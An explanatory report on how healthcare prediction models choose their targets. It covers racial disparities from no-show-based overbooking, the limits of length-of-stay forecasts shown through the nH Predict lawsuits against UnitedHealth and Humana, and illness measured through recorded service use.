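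The researchers worked out mathematically when a racial difference in attendance leads to a difference in waiting, and then tested their results on simulated and real data. With state-of-the-art scheduling, the Black patients in the data set waited about 30 percent longer than the others. The difference is much smaller than in the five-patient example because the two groups' chances of attending overlap a great deal in a real clinic. In the example, every Black patient had a low chance of attending and nobody else did.

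The appointments were real, but the researchers computed the schedules behind the 30 percent figure, so the harm is simulated. Some coverage presented it as observed. Healthcare Brew reported that an algorithm in use at the clinic had forced Black patients to wait up to 30 percent longer, and INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), an announcement from the journal's publisher, presents the figure as something patients experience at doctors' offices.

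In January 2020, Murray, Wachter and Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, published a case study of discrimination by AI in a commercial health-record system, according to HealthLeaders. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, the system's built-in no-show model lets hospitals target overbooking at patients likely to miss appointments, which could harm vulnerable patients.

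### Four ways to change the schedule

Shanklin and colleagues use results from the earlier study to compare four remedies. They measure the loss of schedule quality by how much each remedy raises the weighted cost above that of the standard method.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None |
| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
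| Predictions without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Not statistically significant | 1% |
| Objective protecting whoever waits longest | 8% | 4% |

Without individual predictions, the program assigns every patient the clinic's average chance of attending. Race then doesn't affect who gets a shared slot, but the program can no longer identify pairs of patients who are unlikely to both attend, so the schedule gets considerably worse.

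A milder version of the same idea is to remove the socio-economic inputs (postcode, marital status and employment) but keep the patient's record of past absences, which is correlated with race. A third of the disparity remains, and the predictions become less accurate.

The other two remedies leave the model alone and change the scheduler's objective. The standard objective counts the waiting time of all patients. The race-aware version counts only the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longer, so the scheduler can no longer improve its objective by shifting delays onto that group. This version would protect White patients at a clinic where they were more likely to miss appointments. The other version ignores race and counts the waiting time of the individual patients expected to wait longest.

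The race-aware schedule uses exactly the same predictions as the standard one and changes only the objective, yet the disparity almost disappears. An accurate forecast of attendance therefore does not have to produce unequal waits. Total waiting is a convenient proxy for good service, but it doesn't show how the waiting is divided among patients. The loss of only 1 percent suggests that many schedules perform almost equally well overall but differ a lot in whom they inconvenience. The standard program picks the one with the best score, however small its advantage.

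The target still contributes to the disparity, which also disappears when the clinic stops predicting individual attendance. A clinic can therefore remove it by changing either the target or the objective, but in these results changing the objective involves a much smaller tradeoff.

Samorani and colleagues write that methods like the race-blind objective fail to achieve both efficiency and fairness, while Shanklin and colleagues say that this one largely avoids the trade-off. The results better support Samorani and colleagues, because the method loses as much efficiency as removing socio-economic inputs and leaves almost as large a disparity.

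Harris, one of the researchers, called the race-aware method "a rare win-win-win situation" in the INFORMS announcement. That is probably too generous, because some patients could end up waiting longer. Suppose 30 percent of a clinic's patients are Black and wait 1.3 times as long as the rest. If the clinic equalises waits without changing the average, Black patients will wait about 16 percent less than before and everyone else about 9 percent more. A clinic may well think this fair.

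Some administrators may also hesitate to put race into a scheduling program. Shanklin and colleagues reply that ignoring race leaves the disparity in place. They note that, as of 2022, US law regulated the use of such data in housing, lending and hiring but not in health care. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that clinics could legally use any characteristic to predict no-shows.

### Overbooking in working clinics

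Researchers have tested algorithmic overbooking on real patients, though mainly to see whether it helped the clinic. *Success of Automated Algorithmic Scheduling in an Outpatient Setting* (2014) reports a randomised trial covering 519 half-day sessions by 13 doctors in the dermatology department of Massachusetts General Hospital. In some sessions schedulers double-booked as usual, and in others they followed an algorithm that used each patient's age, insurance, attendance record and the time since booking.

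An average of 15.7 patients attended each session booked with the algorithm, compared with 15.2 under the usual method. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the gain was 0.42 patients per session, which would come to about 1,300 extra appointments a year across the department. The result depends on excluding a fourteenth doctor, for whose sessions the researchers had set up the algorithm wrongly. With that doctor included, the difference shrank to 0.27 and could have been due to chance.

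After each session the doctors rated how busy they had felt, and the ratings were about the same for both methods. The trial's reported results do not include how long patients waited, which is an odd omission because patients bear most of the risk of double-booking. Without waiting times, the results cannot confirm or contradict the simulated 30 percent.

A Veterans Affairs clinic in Los Angeles let some patients choose whether to take an overbooked appointment. *Predictive overbooking and active recruitment increases uptake of endoscopy appointments* (May, Reid and colleagues, 2017) describes how staff identified endoscopy appointments that patients would probably miss and offered the same times to others at short notice. Volunteers could have the procedure within two weeks, but staff warned them that they might wait longer on the day and that the clinic might reschedule a non-critical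 procedure if too many people came.

Over 17 randomly chosen weeks, the clinic recruited 111 extra patients this way, and its endoscopy unit went from 86 to 100 percent of capacity. *Predictive overbooking maximizes endoscopy clinic scheduling*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the average staff working day grew by about 28 minutes, from 7.84 to 8.31 hours.

After adjustment for age, health and other characteristics, African American patients' odds of accepting the offer were about twice those of White patients. Before adjustment, African American patients made up 41 percent of the volunteers and 36 percent of patients booked in the usual way, a difference small enough to be chance. Patients with recorded social or economic difficulties were much less likely to volunteer, perhaps because short notice is harder for them.

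The volunteers accepted a possible delay in return for an earlier appointment. Under ordinary predictive overbooking, the patients in shared slots get nothing in exchange for the delay.

### What a missed appointment measures

To schedule appointments, a clinic needs to know only whether a patient will come, not why. The reason becomes important when the clinic treats the prediction as a judgment of how reliable or deserving the patient is. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that the no-show score is "a little bit like a credit score". Overbooking does give the patients with the worst scores the worst appointments.

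Many absences come from practical obstacles, such as a lack of transport or childcare or an employer who will not give time off. Others come from misunderstandings. The 2014 trial report cites two studies in which forgetting was the most common reason, accounting for 39 and 48 percent of missed appointments. Penn PAIR Center's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* describes a survey of 186 patients who had missed an appointment. The most common explanation, given by 22 percent, was that they had not known they had one.

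Removing the need to travel seems to reduce missed appointments. *Closing the gap* found that the odds of a no-show were 63 percent lower for telehealth visits than for in-person visits. Black patients with telehealth appointments had lower odds of a no-show than White patients with in-person appointments. But among telehealth patients, Black patients still had 1.7 times the odds of White patients, so travel cannot fully explain the racial gap. People who choose telehealth may also differ from those who don't.

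Clinics influence attendance. In *Nudging New York*, a study of 53,149 visits to health centres serving mostly disadvantaged patients, the strongest predictor of a no-show was whether the patient had an assigned regular provider, followed by how far ahead the appointment was booked. This wait was the most influential factor in a study of 1.1 million family medicine appointments in Pennsylvania, reported by Medical Economics (2025). At the Massachusetts General dermatology department, new patients waited an average of 55 days. If a patient forgets a visit booked eight weeks earlier, the clinic records an absence that can count against the patient at the next booking, even though the clinic's own backlog helped to cause it.

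### Using the prediction to offer help

A clinic can also use the list of likely absentees to help people attend. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) describes a randomised trial of this approach, led by Yasir Tarabichi, at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that serves many poorer patients. The trial covered adult internal medicine patients with at least a 15 percent predicted chance of missing their appointment. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of them. If a patient mentioned an obstacle, the scheduler could offer transport or a telehealth visit.

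Among Black patients, the no-show rate was 36 percent lower for those who received a call than for those who did not. The model did not use race, but Tarabichi said minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. A call from a person may have made a difference because MetroHealth's existing automated reminders work less well for people without reliable internet access.

The 36 percent figure is a relative reduction reported in the university's own announcement, which gives no corresponding figure for White patients. The result is good evidence that calls can help Black patients attend, but weaker evidence of how much they narrowed the racial gap. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* reports figures for several groups at a practice for adolescents and young adults. In the year after staff began making calls, missed appointments fell from 31.4 to 27.8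 percent among Black patients, with no significant change among White patients. The study compared one year with the next and had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In an eight-week experiment, the Chilean children's hospital gave its managers a short daily list of the appointments most likely to be missed, and no-shows fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points. In New York, an automated reminder had little effect overall.

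A trial at the University Hospital of Zurich also found no benefit. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) tested reminder calls to patients whom a model had flagged as likely to miss an MRI scan. Of the 274 patients assigned a call, 21.9 percent missed the scan, compared with 22.0 percent of the 460 patients in the control group.

The Zurich staff reached only 158 of the 274 patients. Those who answered missed 18.4 percent of their scans, while those who did not missed 26.7 percent. The calls probably did not cause this difference, because the two groups together missed almost exactly as many scans as the patients nobody called. The simplest explanation is that people who answer the phone are also more likely to keep appointments. The Zurich caller made one attempt and gave a reminder, whereas MetroHealth's schedulers could offer a way around the obstacle.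 That might explain why the two trials had different results, though neither tested it.

If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, an outreach call wastes only a few minutes of staff time, but double-booking the slot gives a patient who was always going to come a worse appointment.

### How accurate the predictions are

An independent test of a no-show model sold by Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, suggests that wrong predictions are common. More than 142 health care organisations use the model. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested its first version on 92,457 adults with appointments at 12 community clinics in north Texas. The patients missed 23 percent of these appointments.

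The test measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who misses an appointment than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The researchers also checked calibration by dividing the average predicted risk by the actual no-show rate, so a ratio below 1 means the model underestimates absences.

| Patients | AUC | Predicted risk divided by actual rate |
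|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Other groups or race not recorded | 0.53 | 1.27 |

The model is therefore only slightly better than chance at predicting who will come. Its average prediction is almost exactly right, but it overestimates the risk for high-risk patients and underestimates it for low-risk ones. The study's calibration slope, which would be 1 if the predictions were spread correctly, was 0.41. By a rough calculation from that slope, patients with a predicted 50 percent risk would miss about a third of their appointments.

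That error would lead a scheduler who double-books two such patients to expect both to come 25 percent of the time, when both would actually come about 45 percent of the time. In the earlier example, the average wait for a patient who attends would rise from 7.5 minutes to about 10. The model's errors would most harm the patients it rates least likely to attend.

Black patients missed more appointments than the model predicted. Agovi and colleagues raise the concern that a clinic that telephoned everyone above a fixed risk would therefore fail to call some Black patients who needed it. If the clinic used the same scores for overbooking, the underprediction would spare some Black patients a shared slot. Correcting the calibration would improve outreach but could make waits more unequal. The ratios compare each group's predictions only with its own actual rate, so they don't show that the model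 gave Black patients lower scores than White patients.

Agovi and colleagues judge the model modestly useful for outreach if a clinic calls patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold between 20 and 30 percent. But even a target as simple as attendance can be defined in different ways, and the benefit depends on the definition. Their main analysis did not count cancellations as no-shows, and the benefit disappeared when they switched to the definition in Epic's second version. The Zurich researchers counted a cancellation with less than two days' notice as a no-show because the hospital could rarely fill the slot in time.

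### How serious the harm is

A 30 percent longer wait may add only a few minutes. If other patients waited 20 minutes, Black patients would wait 26. Six minutes is a small loss compared with missing out on a nurse who coordinates your care, although it could recur at every visit. It is likely to matter more to patients who have trouble getting time off work or paying for childcare, who are among those a no-show model tends to rate as high risk.

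Shanklin and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, patients might not see the doctor at all, which would be a much more serious harm than a delay. This is plausible, since a session could overrun badly or a patient could have to leave, but neither their paper nor the trials of overbooking include counts of such cases.

The largest potential harm is a cycle in which double-booking patients leads them to miss more appointments. In an earlier account of the research, *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani proposed that long waits may make patients less engaged and therefore more likely to miss later appointments. Those absences would raise the patients' predicted risk, so the scheduler would give them more shared slots. Shanklin and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that could discourage people from seeking care.

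Good evidence supports part of the cycle. Past absences raise a patient's predicted risk, and in Zurich the patient's previous no-show rate was among the strongest predictors. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* found that patients who had missed their last appointment at a joint-replacement clinic had 3.6 times the odds of missing the next one. The scheduler's objective leads it to place patients with a high predicted risk in shared slots, and sharing a slot necessarily lengthens the average wait.

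Whether longer waits lead to later absences is much less certain. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* says that long waits can discourage patients from coming back, but as background rather than as a finding. The link between one absence and the next doesn't show that waits are the cause either, since a patient without a car may miss both appointments however long the wait was in between. To test the cycle, a clinic could randomly assign patients with similar predicted risks to shared or single slots, time their waits, and record whether they came to their next appointment. It would also need to count the patients who left before being seen. Agovi and colleagues put "left without being seen" in the same category as completed visits because their target was whether the patient failed to show up.

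## Predicted length of stay and when care ends

Hospitals and insurers often forecast how many days a patient will spend in a hospital or nursing home. A wrong forecast does little harm when it is used only for planning, but it becomes dangerous if an insurer stops paying on the predicted end date. Lawsuits allege that UnitedHealth and Humana, two of the largest US health insurers, did this to older patients using a tool called nH Predict. No court has decided whether they did, and the public evidence is much weaker than the hospital records behind the 2019 study of care-management scores.

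### What a recorded stay measures

A hospital that knows roughly when its patients will leave can plan its beds and staff and arrange home care before the last day. Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay for the care. UnitedHealth and Humana both sell Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits under contract to the government. UnitedHealth Group notes in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that Congress wanted these plans to contain costs and that regulators expect them to reduce unnecessary care. A nursing-home stay after hospitalization is an obvious place to look for savings, since it can last for weeks and the insurer can review it while it continues.

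The goal is to know when a patient will no longer need the facility, but no database records that date. Records contain admission and discharge dates, so the usual target is the number of days between them.

The length of a stay depends on recovery, but also on money, family and the supply of beds. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a qualifying hospital stay, but it charges patients a daily fee from day 21. Someone who cannot afford the fee has a reason to leave on day 20, whether or not they have recovered. A hospital patient who is ready for a nursing home may have to wait for a free bed, and the wait lengthens the recorded hospital stay just as treatment would.

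Suppose two women each break a hip and take 18 days to manage stairs again. One goes home on day 12 because the daughter she lives with can help. The other lives alone, stays until day 18, and then waits six more days for a home-care agency to find her a carer. Their recorded stays are 12 and 24 days, though they recovered at the same speed. A model trained on such records could predict discharge dates well and still be a poor guide to recovery.

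Some of that difference reflects legitimate need. Medicare covers a nursing-home stay if, among other things, the patient needs daily skilled care that "as a practical matter can only be provided in a skilled nursing facility". A patient with nobody at home may meet that test for longer. But the test concerns the individual patient's condition and circumstances, and how long other patients stayed is at most indirect evidence of either.

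Past stays also reflect past decisions about payment. If insurers used to end coverage after two weeks, the records will contain many two-week stays, and a model trained on them will predict two weeks as the normal stay.

### A discharge model in Chicago

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a length-of-stay model at the University of Chicago's hospital. The hospital wanted to identify patients who were likely to leave early, so that case managers could concentrate on them and remove anything that might delay their discharge. Its analysts found that adding a patient's postcode made the predictions more accurate.

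Postcode improved the predictions because patients from better-off areas tended to go home sooner. Ranking patients by their chance of early discharge would therefore have directed case managers towards people from those areas and away from patients with more obstacles to going home. The hospital changed the model before using it, avoiding this harm.

Like the risk scores in care management, the ranking would also have left out how much a case manager could help each patient. For example, one patient might be due to leave in two days and another in six, with two of those six days spent waiting for home equipment. A case manager might save half a day for the first patient and two days for the second. A model that predicts early discharge would rank the first patient higher, even though helping the second would free more bed space.

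A model like this still has early discharge as its target after the postcode is removed. A better target would be the number of days a case manager could save.

### From a forecast to a limit

Under the Chicago model, extra help would have gone to the wrong patients. When an insurer uses a similar forecast to end coverage, patients can lose care they are already receiving.

Suppose ten patients have identical data in a model but turn out to need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25, 32 and 44 days in a nursing home. The median is 17 days and the average is 20, and either would be a reasonable forecast for the next similar patient. The table shows what happens if the insurer stops paying after a fixed number of days and patients leave then.

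| Coverage ends after | Patients cut short | Days of needed care lost | Share of all needed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days (median) | 5 of 10 | 55 | 28% |
| 20 days (average) | 4 of 10 | 42 | 21% |
| 32 days | 1 of 10 | 12 | 6% |

By definition, half of comparable patients need longer than the median. As a forecast, 17 days is too long for some patients and too short for others, and a hospital planning its beds can let many of those errors cancel out. The errors do not cancel when the forecast becomes a limit. Patients who recover quickly go home early anyway, and their unused days do not pass to anyone else. If N is the number of days a patient needs and L is the limit, the patient loses

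max(N − L, 0)

days of care. The loss is zero for everyone who recovers within the limit, and the slowest patient in the example loses 27 of the 44 days needed.

This can happen even with a good target. In the example, the recorded stays are exactly what the patients needed, and the forecast is as accurate as the model's information allows. More information would help the model distinguish the patient who needs 44 days from the one who needs 8. But a median forecast will be too short for half of any group of patients the model cannot tell apart. A limit that rarely ended care too early would have to be close to the longest stay, and it would save the insurer very little.

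Using the forecast as a limit also makes the model look better than it is. With no limit, a forecast of 17 days is wrong by an average of 8 days for these ten patients. If payment stops on day 17, the five slowest patients all leave that day, and the average error falls to 2.5 days.

If developers then retrain the model on the shortened stays, its forecasts can fall. Suppose the model predicts the average stay and the insurer limits similar patients to each new forecast. The forecast drops from 20 days to 15.8, then to 13.9 and 12.7, even though no one recovers faster. A median forecast is more stable and would settle at about 16 days.

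### What nH Predict does

The company naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, known as post-acute care, for Medicare Advantage insurers. It began doing so for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Humana has also used naviHealth, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

Much of the public description of nH Predict comes from the health news site STAT, whose reporting the plaintiffs in both lawsuits rely on. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (Barrows and Hagood, 2023), which opened the case against Humana, cites STAT for how the tool works. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the patient's medical needs, length of stay and a target discharge date. *Judge orders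 UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker’s) quotes UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, which lists the inputs as cognition, mobility and the ability to perform daily activities.

Neither description specifies whether the predicted stay is an average, a median or something else. That matters a great deal for the most damaging report about the tool, that naviHealth set its staff a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted days. Potter cites naviHealth's internal documents as evidence of the target.

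For a patient with a 17-day forecast, 1 percent is about four hours. Hardly any individual stay could match its forecast that closely, so the target probably applied to the total or average across many patients. The ten patients in the earlier example need 200 days of care in total. If the tool predicts the average, its ten forecasts also add up to 200 days, and staff can meet the target without ending anyone's care early. If it predicts the median, the forecasts add up to 170 days, and staff can meet the target only by cutting at least 28 days of needed care.

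The table lists the main claims about nH Predict. "Documented" means that a court filing or a public statement by the company supports the claim, though the claim may still be the company's own account.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth uses the tool for nursing homes, but not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals | Documented | A staff declaration that the court accepted |
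| Inputs include cognition, mobility and daily activities | Documented | Optum's statement |
| The tool compares patients with a database of six million others | Reported | STAT, cited by Barrows and Hagood |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction | Reported | STAT, cited by Barrows and Hagood |
| Staff who departed from the predictions faced discipline or dismissal | Reported and alleged | STAT and the plaintiffs; UnitedHealth denies it |
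| The predictions replaced doctors' decisions about coverage | Alleged | The plaintiffs; UnitedHealth denies it |

The two sides also disagree about who sees the predictions. Optum told Becker's that it shares the predictions with providers and caregivers to help them plan a recovery. Barrows and Hagood allege that patients and doctors rarely see the reports, and that staff refuse requests for them, saying the information is proprietary. If Optum is right, a family could at least challenge a predicted stay that looked too short.

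### Who decides that coverage should end

UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. In Becker's report *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson said the tool helps inform families and providers about the care a patient may need in the facility and afterwards at home. In the transcript of the *Motions Hearing* (2024), the company's lawyer denied that AI replaces "individual decisions by clinicians".

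According to the company's February 2026 brief, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, of whom about 1,500 review patients already in a facility. Under the process it describes, a coordinator can approve further days but cannot refuse them. If it is unclear whether a patient still qualifies, the coordinator refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. UnitedHealth Group states that they review each patient's clinical information before deciding.

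Even if the company describes this arrangement accurately, the forecast could still have a lot of influence. Coordinators decide which cases to refer and when. If their performance reviews depended on keeping stays close to the prediction, they would have a reason to approve more days for a patient who had not reached the predicted date and to refer one who had passed it. A medical director would make every denial, but the forecast would have helped determine which patients' coverage the director reviewed.

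A doctor's involvement is not enough to show that the forecast did no harm. At the hospital in the 2019 study, doctors reviewed patients whom a score had already selected, and their choices barely changed the outcome. Records from naviHealth could show whether its medical directors are more independent. If denials cluster around the predicted discharge date for patients with very different conditions, the forecast is probably acting as a limit. UnitedHealth's account is more convincing if denials follow changes in each patient's condition.

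### What a 90 percent reversal rate can show

The plaintiffs in both cases allege that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed when patients appeal. This allegation is widely repeated as a claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs add that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, so the insurers can expect most denials to stand.

Both figures are poorly supported. UnitedHealth Group denies the reversal figure in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and says that it appears to describe Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market. The appeal rate comes from a different kind of insurance. Barrows and Hagood attribute it in a footnote to a study by the health research organisation KFF of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Healthcare Dive gave the rate in its November 2023 report on the first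 lawsuit without mentioning that it came from marketplace plans.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, repeats the 0.2 percent figure but also gives more relevant ones. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of those denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded.

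Even accurate figures of this kind would leave most denials unexamined. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong lies somewhere between

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The lower figure assumes that every denial without an appeal was correct, and the upper figure assumes that every one was wrong.

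| Figures used | Appealed | Appeals that succeed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

By the plaintiffs' figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 9,980 denials were right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If so, the reversal rate overstates how often denials are wrong. But a frail patient with no family to help may have a strong case and never appeal, so the rate could also understate it.

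A reversal may not mean that the original decision was wrong. Sometimes a doctor supplies paperwork that was missing the first time. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal so that patients never obtain a final ruling, which would make some reversals a legal tactic.

The 2023 figures show that the problem is large, since they imply that at least 300,000 denials were overturned on appeal that year. But those denials covered many kinds of care, and most had nothing to do with nH Predict.

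The reversal rate also isn't the model's error rate, because it measures denials, not forecasts. In the example of ten patients, a limit of 17 days cuts off five people who still need care. All five denials are wrong, even though 17 days is the correct median. A high reversal rate can therefore occur when an insurer misuses an accurate model. Measuring nH Predict's accuracy would require comparing its predicted stays with the number of days patients needed.

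### The Senate investigation

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers denied patients post-acute care. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

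The finding matters because it comes from neither side in the lawsuit. It shows that UnitedHealth denied post-acute care much more often after it changed its system. It is much less clear how much of the increase the predictions caused, since naviHealth also brought in its own coordinators, doctors and procedures. The higher denial rate also does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong, and UnitedHealth could argue that it had previously paid for care that patients did not need.

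Comparing facilities would help separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the company. naviHealth also manages care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where its staff say they do not use nH Predict. If denials rose as much there as in nursing homes, the tool is unlikely to be the main cause, but a rise mostly in nursing homes would strengthen the case against it. The plaintiffs asked for documents about policies at the other facilities, but the court ruled them irrelevant because UnitedHealth did not use the tool there. The plaintiffs may lose some of the evidence needed for the comparison as a result.

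### The Lokken case

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Healthcare Dive's summary of the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice. His family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later.

In its September 2026 answer, UnitedHealth admits that Lokken went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, that he received physical therapy in early July and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. It does not admit that nH Predict had anything to do with the decision.

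Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed the other two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care, and the remaining dispute is about whether the company kept that promise.

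Patients must normally complete Medicare's four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal. At that stage of the case he had to assume their allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the company did this.

Narrowing the case limits what it can establish about the prediction target. Whether UnitedHealth broke its promise depends on whether doctors or software made the decisions, not on how good the forecast was. A court can settle that question without considering whether past stays are a good measure of what patients need.

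UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. A judge refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a much wider range of material, including:

- policies and training on nursing-home claims since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth began using the tool
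- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- any savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- appraisal and pay records for the staff who make recommendations about post-acute care
- its internal AI review board's work on nH Predict

The appraisal records could confirm or refute the reported 1 percent target. But UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what the company wanted from the forecasts but not exactly how the tool produces them, or whether its developers retrain it on stays that the company has shortened.

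By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about how to measure the damage. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs describe one measure as the extra amount members paid for insurance worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. On 10 August, in *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group had asked to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs replied that the request came far too late, and that they were complaining about a service they had not received rather than about the approved price.

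Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the new defence on 1 September and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. UnitedHealth filed its revised answer three days after the hearing. At that point the court had not certified the case as a class action, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other members. In mid-October, the most recent major filing on Georgetown Law's litigation tracker was another scheduling order, dated 18 September.

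The case against Humana has followed a similar course. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky granted part of the company's request to dismiss it and refused the rest (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*). Claims for breach of contract and fraud survived, according to Becker's. A July 2026 *Scheduling Order* gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to submit expert reports in support of a class action.

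Calculating how much members overpaid would measure what the broken promise cost them, but it would not show how many patients left care too soon or what happened to them afterwards. So far, the lawsuits offer only individual accounts of this. JoAnne Barrows was 86 when she broke her leg in November 2021, and her doctors told her to put no weight on it for six weeks. She alleges that Humana ended her coverage after about two weeks in a rehabilitation facility and rejected her appeals. Her family moved her to a cheaper assisted-living home, where the complaint says her condition worsened, and then took her home while she still could not use the leg.

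## Recorded service use as a measure of illness or need

Hospital admissions, emergency visits, most diagnoses and the length of a nursing-home stay all depend on more than the patient's health. They are recorded only when someone has contact with a service, so a model trained to predict them predicts partly who is ill and partly who uses services. Since 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used such a model to help decide which homeless people get housing.

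### How an illness gets into the data

For a stroke to appear in hospital records, a person has to have one and go to hospital. A doctor then has to recognise it, and someone has to enter the right code. If nobody gets the diagnosis by mistake, the chance of a recorded stroke is

P(recorded) = P(ill) × P(seeks care) × P(diagnosed) × P(coded)

where each chance applies to people who have got through the earlier steps. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have the same amount of illness but differ in how readily they go to a doctor and how often the doctor finds the problem.

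| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seek care | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) |
| Receive the diagnosis | 810 (90%) | 560 (80%) |
| Have it coded | 770 (95%) | 532 (95%) |
| Recorded rate in the whole group | 7.7% | 5.3% |

A model that accurately predicts recorded illness will rate group A as sicker. If the recording rate is the same for everyone within a group, a score of 7.7 percent means a true risk of 10 percent for someone in group A and 14.5 percent for someone in group B. No one can detect this mistake from the records alone, because a healthier group with 6.9 percent illness and group A's access to care would have the same recorded rate as group B, 5.3 percent.

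Illness goes unrecorded more often in some groups than in others. Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* that Florida emergency departments were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. *ER Doctors Commonly Miss More Strokes Among Women* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2014) describes an earlier analysis of federal data, which found that doctors were more likely to miss early signs of stroke in women, minorities and people under 45.

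Researchers can count missed strokes because later events often reveal that a patient had one. With many other conditions, nothing later reveals a missed case, so nobody can work out from the records how unequally cases were recorded.

### Unlikely predictors of stroke

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, showed how this can make a model's predictions misleading. Using the electronic health records of patients who visited a large academic hospital's emergency department, they trained a model to predict stroke from demographic details and earlier diagnoses. In principle, such a model could alert doctors to patients who need urgent tests.

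Two of the strongest predictors, an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, made medical sense. The others included an accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, screening for colon cancer and acute sinusitis, none of which has a plausible link to stroke.

These factors all identify people who go to the doctor. Someone who attends cancer screening or seeks treatment for a blocked nose will probably also go to hospital if an arm feels weak for an hour. Someone who avoids doctors may wait for the weakness to pass, in which case a mild stroke is never recorded. If 90 percent of people with a past sinusitis diagnosis would seek care for a stroke and only 60 percent of others would, sinusitis would appear to raise the risk of stroke by half even if it had no effect.

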